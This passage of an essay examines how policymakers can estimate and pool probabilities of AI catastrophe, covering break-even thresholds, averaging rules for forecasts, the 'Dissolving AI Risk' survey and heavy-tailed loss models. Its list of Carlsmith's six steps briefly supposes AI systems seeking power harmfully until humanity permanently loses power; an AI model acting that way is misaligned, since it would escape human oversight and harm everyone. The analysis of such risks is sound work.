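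Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for mistakes in their models, but observe that no model can supply the probability that it is itself wrong. The corrected number therefore depends on the forecaster's opinion, and it can easily be too high. titotal imagines a man who knows little about volcanoes and, out of humility, gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Knowing little about a subject is a reason to doubt a very small number, but it doesn't justify 5%.

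Adding independent arguments is a better remedy than making a larger guess. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider that gave three arguments against danger from black holes. Established physics implies that any black holes would decay at once. If they didn't decay, they should also keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes without harm. Even if both conclusions were wrong, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

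An AI developer could argue both that a model lacks a dangerous ability and that its safeguards would prevent serious harm even if it had the ability. If each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. If both arguments rely on the same test of the model, that chance could be close to 10%.

### What follows from refusing to give a number

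A minister who refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide whether to adopt a safeguard against it. Price, a Cambridge philosopher, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision makers have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. The paper gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither group had data from many past launches. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, so the engineers' rough judgement was far closer.

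The comparison makes AI forecasters look better informed than they are, as Price partly concedes, because shuttle engineers knew the machine they were judging, while nobody has yet built the AI systems that cause most concern. Still, the shuttle case shows that a number can be useful without a long record of past cases.

A decision made without a stated estimate implies only whether the risk is above or below a threshold. In cost-benefit terms, a minister who declines the 30-unit safeguard acts as if the risk were below 3%, and one who buys it acts as if it were higher. Neither has to choose between 5% and 40%. Someone who objects to precise numbers can therefore still ask officials which side of the threshold they think is right, and why.

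Uncertainty also weakens the case for inaction. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented on their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident in that claim either. The reader added that policies should help on balance whether the risk is high or negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions, because a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Price places the burden on those who dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring an extinction risk would do far more harm than wrongly preparing for one. Better forecasts would not resolve this disagreement, which is about who should bear the consequences of an error. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle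 is most persuasive against bans and licences, and much less persuasive against a safeguard that a government funds.

Numbers also make forecasters easier to hold to account. "Negligible" could mean 1% or one in a billion, so nobody can later show that it was wrong. If a forecaster moves from 10% to 2% in a year, readers can ask what changed. But a number gives little accountability if readers don't know what to do with it. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, an example Narayanan and Kapoor mention. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind each estimate, which seems a reasonable condition for using one in policy.

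### Scenarios, milestones and robust policies

Narayanan and Kapoor have since extended their objection from the probabilities to the whole cost-benefit calculation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that it is uncertain whether a policy will help or harm, and by how much. For instance, limiting who may build powerful AI might contain a dangerous system, but it would also concentrate power in a few companies.

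They call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements later settled whether it would. The 2% was still a sound estimate when astronomers made it. A risk can be speculative in this sense and have a defensible number, so the case against AI estimates has to rest on the weakness of the evidence.

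The dispute now extends well beyond forecasting. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they find it hard to reach a middle ground with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid AI progress. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without first giving it the right goals. Two groups with such different expectations are unlikely to agree on a probability, so it is worth asking how much policymakers can decide without one.

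A scenario shows how a disaster might unfold and what warning signs would come before it, but not how much to spend. The value of the 30-unit safeguard depends on how likely rapid progress is, and a description of rapid progress can't establish its likelihood. Vivid scenarios can also mislead, because people tend to overestimate the likelihood of events that come easily to mind.

Forecasts of milestones, such as when AI will pass a given test or replace a given share of jobs, are easier to check. Narayanan and Kapoor favour them for this reason, and wrong forecasts do get identified, as the virology forecasts in the biosecurity study were. But it is difficult to connect the milestone to the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a forecast on the website Metaculus that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for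 policy because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

The remaining option is to choose policies that help across a wide range of risks. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends several that should do good whatever the future of AI, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and requirements to report harmful incidents. A government can adopt these without deciding between 0.38% and 3%. But the essay also favours making powerful models openly available, while acknowledging that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. No policy on open models is safe under both views, so a government that chooses one is making a judgement about probability, even if it never states a number.

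### A number, a bound or an argument

An adviser can start by calculating the break-even probability and checking whether serious estimates fall on both sides of it. If a safeguard against AI extinction cost 1 unit instead of 30 and prevented the same 1,000-unit loss, it would be worth buying at any risk above 0.1%. Both medians from the 2022 tournament and the AI experts' lower quartile exceed that. The adviser can therefore report a bound, "above 0.1% in the view of most AI experts", without settling the exact figure.

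A bound is also the right way to report a very small calculated risk. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is, the argument can't support a claim that the risk is below one in a million.

A single number has to pass harder tests. The forecaster should be able to name the data, model or reasons that produced it. The answer should stay on the same side of the break-even point when the question is asked in another format. The public's answers of 5% and 1 in 15 million fail this test for a threshold of 3%. Some event within the next few years should be able to provide evidence against the number. Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on work by Friedman and Zeckhauser, whose criteria for confidence in an estimate include a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion. A forecast of AI incidents that kill 50 people by 2031 could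 meet most of these tests, while a forecast of extinction by 2100 currently meets few of them. An adviser can still report the extinction forecast as a survey of opinion, in which half of the AI experts in the tournament answered between 0.25% and 12%.

When estimates fall far on both sides of the threshold and shift with the wording, the adviser should first present the argument for how the harm would come about, which steps have evidence, and what observation would make the danger more or less believable. The adviser can still give the minister the 3% threshold, which doesn't rest on any forecast. The minister then has to judge whether the argument makes a risk above 3% credible, which is easier than choosing a figure between 0.25% and 12%.

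## Summarise a set of differing probabilities

An adviser who decides to report a number often has several to choose from. Suppose five forecasters put the probability of the 1,000-unit loss at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 30%. The mean is 8.5%, the median is 2%, and the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 2.1%. Only the mean is above the 3% break-even probability, so the adviser's choice of pooling rule determines whether the minister buys the safeguard.

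The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The geometric mean of five odds is the fifth root of their product. Here the product is about 4.9 billionths, and its fifth root is 0.0218. Dividing 0.0218 by 1.0218 converts these odds back into a probability of 2.1%.

Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, and makes it easier to see how this rule differs from the mean. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a paper on combining AI forecasts, treats the mean and this rule as versions of one procedure, which converts each forecast to some scale, averages the results, and converts the average back. On the probability scale, 0.1% and 0.5% are almost equal, and 30% is far from both. But 1% is about as far from 0.1% as it is from 10% on the log-odds scale.

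The table shows what happens to each summary when one forecaster leaves the panel or gives a different answer.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five forecasts | 8.5% | 2% | 2.1% |
| Without the 30% forecast | 3.15% | 1.25% | 1.0% |
| Without the 0.1% forecast | 10.6% | 6% | 4.5% |
| With 0.1% lowered to one in a million | 8.5% | 2% | 0.5% |

All three rules can depend heavily on one forecaster, although people often cite this as a reason to avoid the mean. Removing the highest forecaster cuts the mean by almost two-thirds, though it stays just above 3%. Removing the lowest forecaster, who answered 0.1%, changes the result under both the median and the geometric mean of odds from not buying the safeguard to buying it. The geometric mean also falls by three-quarters if that person answers one in a million instead, and it is zero if anyone on the panel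 answers exactly zero.

### One analyst with five models

Suppose the five figures come from a single analyst, who has five models of how AI might develop. The analyst believes that exactly one model is right and has no idea which. If w₁ is the analyst's credence in the first model and p₁ is the probability of the loss according to that model, then:

P(loss) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ + w₅p₅

This is the ordinary rule for adding up the separate ways something can happen. With a credence of 20% in each model, the answer is 8.5%, the simple mean of the models' probabilities.

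Counting cases gives the same result. If there were 5,000 decisions like this one, with each model right in 1,000 of them, the loss would occur 1 + 5 + 20 + 100 + 300 = 426 times, or in 8.5% of cases. Buying the safeguard every time would cost 150,000 units, while never buying it would cost 426,000. An analyst who acted on the median or the geometric mean of odds would never buy it.

A minister who doubts the high figures can also use the formula to test how much those doubts matter. The 10% and 30% models average 20%, and the other three average about 0.9%. If the minister splits credence equally within each group, the overall risk passes 3% once the two high models together receive more than about 11% of the total credence. It may be easier to judge whether they deserve that much than to pick a single probability.

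Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, reached the same conclusion for decision analysts, using the failure of nuclear power plants as the example. He imagines a number that you would adopt as your probability if you knew it. While you are unsure of that number, consistency requires you to use its mean as your probability of a single event.

In a footnote to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that scoring rules lead an unsure forecaster to report a mean. They add that what people intuitively call the forecaster's "true belief" might be closer to the median. They are right about the incentive, because reporting the mean minimises expected squared error.

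But that isn't a defect of the scoring rules. For the analyst with five models, a median of 2% means the right model is at least as likely to give a risk of 2% or less as a higher one. That may be worth telling the minister, but it describes the models, and the analyst would lose money by betting on the event at 2%.

### Five people with different evidence

When five people give different probabilities, each answer is evidence of what that person knows. There may be no single right answer among them, and several may add useful information. The best way to combine the answers depends on how much the five people's knowledge overlaps.

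The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which no average works. Two experts start at 50%, gather independent evidence, and each arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence divides the odds by three, so together the evidence should divide them by nine, which gives 10%. If both had instead started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined answer would be 50%. Someone who knew only that both experts now say 25% could not tell whether the answer should be 10% or 50%.

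Nobody knows how much the evidence used by AI risk forecasters overlaps. In practice, people choose a pooling rule because it has been accurate on other questions or has properties they want.

The geometric mean of odds has a good record. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) cites two 2014 studies of forecasting tournaments, by Baron and colleagues and by Satopää and colleagues. In the second, which pooled about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, its average squared error was 0.130, against 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts cut the mean's error to 0.122, so out-of-date forecasts added more error than the choice of rule did.

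The evidence on averaging log odds is mixed. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) pooled five independent runs of an AI forecasting system and found that averaging log odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities. Averaging log odds did help when a run failed and the system recorded a default of 50%. If the other four runs each give 95%, the failed run lowers the mean probability by nine percentage points but the log-odds average by only about four.

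In both 2014 studies, researchers improved the scores further by "extremizing", which means multiplying the average log odds by a number above 1 to push the pooled forecast away from 50%. This helps when each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. A multiplier of 1.5 would cut the invented panel's estimate from 2.1% to 0.3%.

Pushing forecasts away from 50% would be a bad idea for an AI catastrophe. It makes sense if a person with no evidence would say 50%, but few people would start at 50% for the death of a tenth of humanity. *Every pooling rule has its world* also shows that the multiplier should be smaller when forecasters exaggerate, and nobody can measure whether people forecasting AI risk do. None of these tests involved catastrophes, so they are weak evidence about which rule to trust when some answers are near 1 in 1,000.

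### Updating on new evidence

The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their estimates are pooled. Suppose all five forecasters agree that a test result is three times as likely if the loss is coming as if it isn't. Each should then triple their odds. The geometric mean of their new odds gives 6.1%, and so does tripling the odds of the old pooled estimate. The mean of the probabilities gives 21.8% if an adviser pools first and then updates, but 17.8% if the forecasters update first.

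Defenders of the mean rightly reply that the inconsistency comes from keeping the weights equal after evidence that should have changed them. The forecaster who said 30% thought the test result more likely than the others did, so that forecaster should get more weight once it appears. If the adviser adjusts the weights in proportion to how likely each forecaster thought the result was, averaging and updating in either order gives 21.8%.

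Pettigrew and Weisberg examine a stronger version of the consistency argument in *Geometric Pooling*. Two people start with the same opinions about a coin and then watch different tosses. If they geometrically pool their probabilities for every possible sequence of tosses, they get exactly the opinion they would have reached by sharing their evidence. But anyone who knows all those probabilities can work out what each person saw, and might as well use the evidence directly.

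Their other results give some support to the plain mean. If the two people have seen equally many tosses, then for a wide range of starting opinions, pooling their views about the coin's bias geometrically gives the same prediction for the next toss as taking the plain mean of their two predictions.

Suppose two engineers each test the same device 100 times, and both start out treating every failure rate as equally likely. One sees 2 failures and estimates a 2.9% chance that the next use fails. The other sees 18 and estimates 18.6%. An engineer who started the same way and saw all 200 results would estimate 10.4%. The mean of the two estimates is close to that, at 10.8%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 7.7%.

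The geometric rule, which averages log odds, does better when some people have seen more evidence than others. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who follow the same stream of news but stop reading at different, unknown times. Those who read longest tend to have the most extreme forecasts, and averaging log odds gives those forecasts more influence. In the simulations, this was more accurate than averaging probabilities, and the advantage grew as the news became more volatile.

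The choice of average depends partly on why the forecasters disagree. If they have seen different samples of similar size, the mean is close to right. If the people with extreme answers are better informed, the geometric mean of odds is likely to be more accurate. With AI risk, the people near 0.1% and the people near 30% both believe they are better informed.

### Bets and expected losses

The case for averaging probabilities depends on how people use the result. *Average probabilities, not log odds* begins with an example of three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A minister who used these figures to set aside money for each outcome would leave 2.5% of the probability uncovered.

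A commenter proposes scaling the three figures up so that they total 100%. The probability of the first outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked the experts about the other two. The mean gives each outcome a probability of one third without scaling.

Expected loss is also proportional to probability, not to log odds. In the panel whose lowest forecaster answers one in a million, the geometric mean of odds is 0.5%. A minister who relied on that figure would refuse to pay even 6 units to prevent the 1,000-unit loss, although one forecaster in five puts the risk at 30%. Changing the lowest forecaster's answer from 0.1% to one in a million reduces that forecaster's expected loss by only about one unit, so it shouldn't have much effect on what the minister is willing to pay.

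Another commenter argues against the mean with a lottery example. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1%, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain. The tenth person is obviously wrong, and the median would have stayed at 1 in 100 million.

The person who replies agrees that plain averaging is wrong here and recommends something like a trimmed median, but gives a second case with the same numbers. Ten people estimate how likely you are to catch, within a year, a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine base their estimate on the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth searches a database, finds the sequence in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. Only the tenth person's estimate is worth using in this case, but any rule based on the ten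 numbers alone would give the same answer in both cases.

The mean seems the better default for deciding whether to buy a safeguard, because it treats each forecaster as possibly right and measures what the minister stands to lose. But an adviser who reports the 8.5% should also give the median, identify the two forecasts that produce most of the mean, and explain why those forecasters answered as they did. If the 30% turns out to be the lottery kind of mistake, the adviser should openly give it less weight instead of switching to a rule that hides the forecast.

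### "Dissolving AI Risk"

The 2022 essay "Dissolving AI Risk" shows how much a pooling rule can change a conclusion. It was an entry in a contest in which the Future Fund, a charitable fund, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views about AI. The fund had given 3% as an example of a risk estimate low enough to alter its plans. The essay's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI was 1.6%.

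The essay used a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which disaster requires every one of a series of steps. Its version had six:

1. People have strong incentives to build powerful AI systems that plan and act.
2. Making those systems pursue the intended goals is hard.
3. Nobody deliberately orders the AI to wipe out humanity, which would count as misuse instead.
4. Some systems meet situations in which they seek power in harmful ways.
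5. This grows until humanity permanently loses power.
6. The result is an existential catastrophe.

Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The simple estimate was 18.7%. It was calculated by taking the geometric mean of the odds for each step, converting each mean to a probability, and multiplying the six probabilities.

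The essay then ran 5,000 simulations. Each simulation picked a random respondent's answer separately for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used this method in 2018 to argue that the absence of visible alien civilisations is not surprising. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or more. The geometric mean of odds across all 5,000 was 1.6%.

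The essay attributed the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% to uncertainty that earlier estimates had ignored. A very low probability at one step makes the whole product small, and high probabilities at other steps can't make up for it because none can exceed 100%. This explains why the typical simulated risk was low, but it doesn't lower the mean.

If an optimist gives each of two steps a 10% probability and a pessimist gives each 90%, each step averages 50% and the simple estimate is 25%. Drawing an answer for each step independently produces four equally likely products (1%, 9%, 9% and 81%), whose mean is also 25%. When X and Y are independent, the mean of X × Y equals the mean of X times the mean of Y, so uncertainty about the steps doesn't change the mean of the product. By contrast, the geometric mean of the four products' odds corresponds to a probability of 12.5%.

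Critics argued that the essay should have led with the mean of its simulations, which they correctly gave as 9.7%. This figure can be checked because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. The essay's author later averaged the answers to each of the six steps and multiplied the means, which gave 9.74%. The simulations gave 9.65%, and the gap of 0.09 percentage points is no more than chance would produce in 5,000 draws.

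Using the plain mean for each step instead of the geometric mean of odds lowers the estimate from 18.7% to 9.7%, because many answers were high and those close to 100% pull a log-odds average upwards. The further fall to 1.6% comes entirely from how the essay summarised the simulated risks.

Drawing each step from a different respondent also removed the correlation between steps, because it created imaginary people who were optimistic about one step and pessimistic about the next. In the example with two steps, keeping each person's answers together gives products of 1% and 81%, with a mean of 41% instead of 25%. The author recalculated the survey results with each respondent's six answers kept together, and the table compares these results with the simulations.

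| How the answers were combined | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own six answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Answers drawn from different respondents | 1.6% | 9.7% |

Removing the correlations cut the mean by nearly half, although the author thought they were too small to undermine the approach. Whether to keep them depends on their cause. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to align may also have good reasons to think it will be easy to contain, and mixing the answers discards those reasons. If the correlation reflects only an optimistic or pessimistic temperament, there is less reason to preserve it. Both means are well above the Future Fund's 3%, and both geometric means are below it.

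The 1.6% was also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When the author dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%. The author had already replaced answers of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%, because odds of zero or infinity would have broken the calculation. As a result, a respondent who answered 99.9% was treated as more certain than one who answered 100%.

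The essay's practical advice is better supported than its estimate of 1.6%. If the risk is probably very low but possibly above 50%, research that reveals which is the case could be very valuable. The spread of simulated risks supports that advice, and the essay could have reported the spread without reducing it to a single number.

### Who is on the panel

The choice of rule matters less when all the forecasts fall on the same side of the threshold. In February 2026, organisers surveyed attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of leaders and thinkers who work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and all lay between 5% and 95%.

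If this outcome caused the 1,000-unit loss, the 30-unit safeguard would be worth buying even at the lowest probability given. A 300-unit safeguard would break even at a probability of 30%, so it would be worth buying based on the mean but not the median.

But few people who think the danger is negligible will attend a meeting of this kind. One critic of the survey also objected that the organisers chose guests partly because they shared a set of ideas, then gave them essays promoting some of those ideas. A pooling rule cannot correct for leaving people out of the survey. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Adding a few dozen superforecasters to the summit's panel would change the summary figure far more than using the mean instead of the median.

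The respondents also differed about what they were forecasting. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad for humanity. Another would not count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. Part of the spread from 5% to 95% therefore comes from respondents interpreting the question differently, and averaging their answers doesn't remove that difference.

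### Risks that recur every year

The mean is the right probability for a single event, but it can mislead when people face the same risk repeatedly. If the chance of catastrophe is known to be 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99^100, or 37%.

Now suppose the yearly risk is either 0% or 2%, with equal probability, and stays the same for the whole century. The mean yearly risk is again 1%. But the chance of surviving the century is 100% if the yearly risk is 0% and 13% (0.98^100) if it is 2%, which averages to 57%.

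The difference arises because each safe year is evidence that the risk is zero. After 50 years without a catastrophe, the probability that the yearly risk is 2% has fallen from 50% to about 27%, and the mean yearly risk has fallen from 1% to about 0.5%. If the yearly risk were known to be 1%, it would still be 1% after 50 safe years.

Howard limits the rule about means to a single occurrence with no further information. A century of exposure involves repeated chances of catastrophe, and each year provides further information. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units whenever it came, the expected loss over the century would be 634 units with the known risk and 434 with the uncertain one. A safeguard that cost 500 units and prevented the catastrophe for the whole century would be worth buying only with the known risk. One year's protection would be worth 10 units in both cases.

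The error can be much larger when forecasters disagree more. If one expert puts an institution's yearly chance of collapse at 10% and another at 0.1%, the mean is about 5%, which implies that it will last about 20 years on average. But the first expert expects it to last 10 years and the second 1,000, so someone who trusts them equally should expect about 505. An adviser who wants a probability for a whole century should ask each forecaster for that probability and average the answers, rather than average their yearly risks and convert the result to a century.

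## Summarise losses when rare disasters dominate

The safeguard example has so far assumed a loss of exactly 1,000 units. But nobody knows how large an AI catastrophe would be, and a few possible outcomes may be so much worse than the rest that they account for most of the average loss. Two advisers who agree on the probability of every outcome can then report losses that differ more than tenfold, because one gives the median and the other the mean.

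### Two heavy-tailed losses

Analysts often model a loss with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. This shape arises when a loss is the product of many uncertain factors. If the median loss is 10 units and the standard deviation is a factor of ten, about two-thirds of outcomes fall between 1 and 100 units. The mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the loss, here ln 10 or about 2.3. The mean is therefore about 14 times the median, or 142 units, and 87.5% of outcomes fall below it.

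The worst 1% of outcomes, those above roughly 2,100 units, account for 49% of the mean. Weighting each outcome by its size moves the centre of the bell curve up by σ standard deviations, which is 2.30 here. The worst 1% begins at 2.33, almost exactly at the new centre, so about half of the expected loss lies beyond that point. An analyst who discarded the worst 1% as outliers would cut the mean nearly in half.

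A power law can have an even heavier tail. Suppose that when an AI disaster kills at least 1,000 people, the chance that it kills more than x people is 1,000/x. This power law has an exponent of 1 because the chance is inversely proportional to x. The table shows how summaries of this distribution depend on the largest death toll the analyst considers possible.

| Largest possible death toll | Median | 99th percentile | Mean | Expected shortfall (worst 1%) |
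|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2,000 | 91,000 | 6,900 | 240,000 |
| 8 billion | 2,000 | 100,000 | 15,900 | 1.1 million |

The mean is very nearly 1,000 × ln(cap/1,000), which grows without limit as the cap rises. Expected shortfall, the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, depends even more on the cap, while the two quantiles hardly change.

A report that gives a mean or an expected shortfall for such a loss should therefore state the cap and how the analyst applied it. The table leaves out larger disasters. Counting each of them as exactly a million deaths would raise the first mean from 6,900 to 7,900.

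### Why past averages mislead

With the cap at eight billion, half of the mean of 15,900 deaths comes from disasters that kill more than 2.8 million people, and only one disaster in 2,800 is that large. A historical record of 50 disasters would have a 98% chance of including none that large. The average of a typical record would be about 5,700 deaths, little more than a third of the true mean. If one of the 50 disasters killed five million people, the average would rise above 100,000.

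When rare disasters dominate losses, collecting more data makes the average more reliable only very slowly. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, consider a power law with an exponent of about 1.13, which fits the saying that 20% of cases produce 80% of the total. An average from this distribution needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 from a bell curve. If the exponent is 1 or less and losses have no cap, the sample average never settles down because the distribution has no finite mean.

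### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that heavy tails can make cost-benefit analysis fail. He starts from the fact that scientists must estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, nobody knows exactly how wide it is. Averaging over all possible widths produces a distribution with a heavier tail than the bell curve, and no finite amount of further data fully removes the difference.

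Weitzman also assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as people approach having nothing. Under the averaged distribution, as poverty deepens, this value rises faster than the probability of such poverty falls. The expected value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, which seems to imply that society should sacrifice almost everything today to secure it. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

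Weitzman (2011) describes the problem as a race between falling probabilities and rising damages. Suppose each worse scenario is a tenth as likely as the one before. If it is also five times as bad, it adds half as much to the expected loss as the previous scenario did, and the total is finite. If it is twenty times as bad, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit.

In a 2010 draft, the climate economist William Nordhaus replies that the theorem holds only if the uncertainty has a heavy enough tail and people are so averse to risk that the harm from losing consumption grows without bound as consumption nears zero. If either condition fails, the expected loss is finite and a government can weigh it against the cost of prevention. But a finite expected loss can still depend almost entirely on where the analyst sets the limit, as it does with the power law.

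Whether a particular model meets the conditions can partly be tested with data. In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol estimated how heavy the tails were in three standard models of climate damage. Two did not support the theorem, and the third supported it only when it gave heavy weight to the distant future. The philosopher Dethier thinks Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities governments should consider when making decisions. If that is right, better data would not settle their disagreement.

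### The dispute over pandemic forecasts

In a similar dispute over COVID-19 in 2020, Nassim Taleb and colleagues objected to forecasts that gave a single death toll. Pasquale Cirillo and Taleb had estimated a tail exponent below 1 from 72 historical pandemics, each with more than 1,000 deaths. Taleb and colleagues argue that if that estimate is right, a forecast of the average is almost useless even when it turns out to be accurate, and governments should study the extremes and act early.

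They also show how modest uncertainty about growth can produce such a tail. Suppose an outbreak multiplies by e^r, where r follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2, so the chance that r exceeds t is e^(−t/2). The chance that the outbreak multiplies by more than x is then x^(−1/2). This is a power law with an exponent of one half, which has no finite mean, even though the mean of r is finite.

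Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, agree that the forecasts were bad but put much of the blame on poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and selective reporting. They recommend forecasting whole distributions and checking them against results. They also argue that governments planning for extreme outcomes should consider the worst harm lockdowns could do.

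Ioannidis and colleagues also accuse Taleb and colleagues of selection bias, arguing that tens of millions of outbreaks must have ended after a couple of deaths. Taleb and colleagues reply that studying extremes requires selecting them, and that random subsets of 30 of the 72 pandemics gave similar exponents.

Both arguments have some force because they concern different quantities. The exponent describes how bad a pandemic is likely to get once it has killed 1,000 people, not how many outbreaks reach that point. If only one new outbreak in 10,000 does, a mean of 15,900 deaths per large pandemic adds only about 1.6 deaths to the expected toll of a new outbreak. An adviser on AI risk also needs both quantities, but has no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the list of 72 pandemics from which to estimate either.

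Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, concluded that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard."

### Exceedance curves and expected shortfall

An exceedance curve shows the probability that losses reach each possible size. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Risk Curve* gives an example with two possible accidents. One kills 10 people and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, and the other kills 100 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The chance of at least 10 deaths in a year is 1.1%, and the chance of at least 100 is 0.1%.

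*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a founding paper of nuclear risk analysis, defines risk as a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a consequence. Adding up the likelihoods from the worst scenario downwards gives the exceedance curve. Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as "probability times consequence" because that equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. If the curves for two reactor designs cross, neither design is simply riskier, because one may have more small accidents and the other more large ones.

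Kaplan and Garrick think one curve is still not enough, because analysts are unsure where to draw it. They imagine running a reactor for millions of years and counting how often each level of damage occurs. This frequency describes chance, but analysts who haven't run the experiment have only degrees of belief about what it would be. They should therefore draw a family of curves, so that a reader can see, for example, that they are 90% confident the frequency of severe accidents is no higher than a given value.

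The table applies this to an invented AI loss of 0, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 units. Optimists and pessimists each have a curve, and the last column weights the two curves equally.

| Summary | Optimists' curve | Pessimists' curve | Equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least 10 | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Chance of losing at least 100 | 1% | 10% | 5.5% |
| Chance of losing at least 1,000 | 0.1% | 4% | 2.05% |
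| Chance of losing 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Median loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean loss | 3.7 | 137 | 70 |
| Expected shortfall (worst 1%) | 280 | 10,000 | 5,545 |
| Mean if a loss of 10,000 counts as 1,000 | 2.8 | 47 | 25 |

Suppose the 30-unit safeguard would prevent all of these losses. With equal credence in the two curves, the mean loss is 70 units, so the safeguard is worth buying. The chance of losing at least 1,000 units is about 2%, below the 3% break-even probability in the running example. A minister who treated every such loss as exactly 1,000 units would therefore decline the safeguard, overlooking that a quarter of those losses are ten times larger.

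Keeping the curves separate shows what research could change. A study might reveal which curve is right, though not whether a disaster will happen under it. The safeguard is worth its price if the minister thinks there is more than about a 20% chance that the pessimists are right. Nobody can check that judgement from the combined column alone.

Taleb and colleagues call exceedance probabilities essentially useless for managing risk because they don't show how far losses might exceed the threshold. Under an uncapped power law with exponent α, losses above a threshold K average K × α/(α − 1), which is three times the threshold when α is 1.5 and eleven times when α is 1.1. The objection is fair for a single probability, such as a 2% chance of losing at least 1,000 units, but weaker for a curve that extends to the worst outcomes, especially if the report also gives expected shortfall. Bank regulators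 use expected shortfall because it reflects the size of losses beyond a threshold. But it requires a credible estimate of the tail, and a small error in α can multiply it several times.

Any list of scenarios may also omit the worst one. Kaplan and Garrick recommend an "other" category with its own probability, based partly on the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. For a new technology, that fact is only weak evidence that the probability is low.

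### What recent AI models publish

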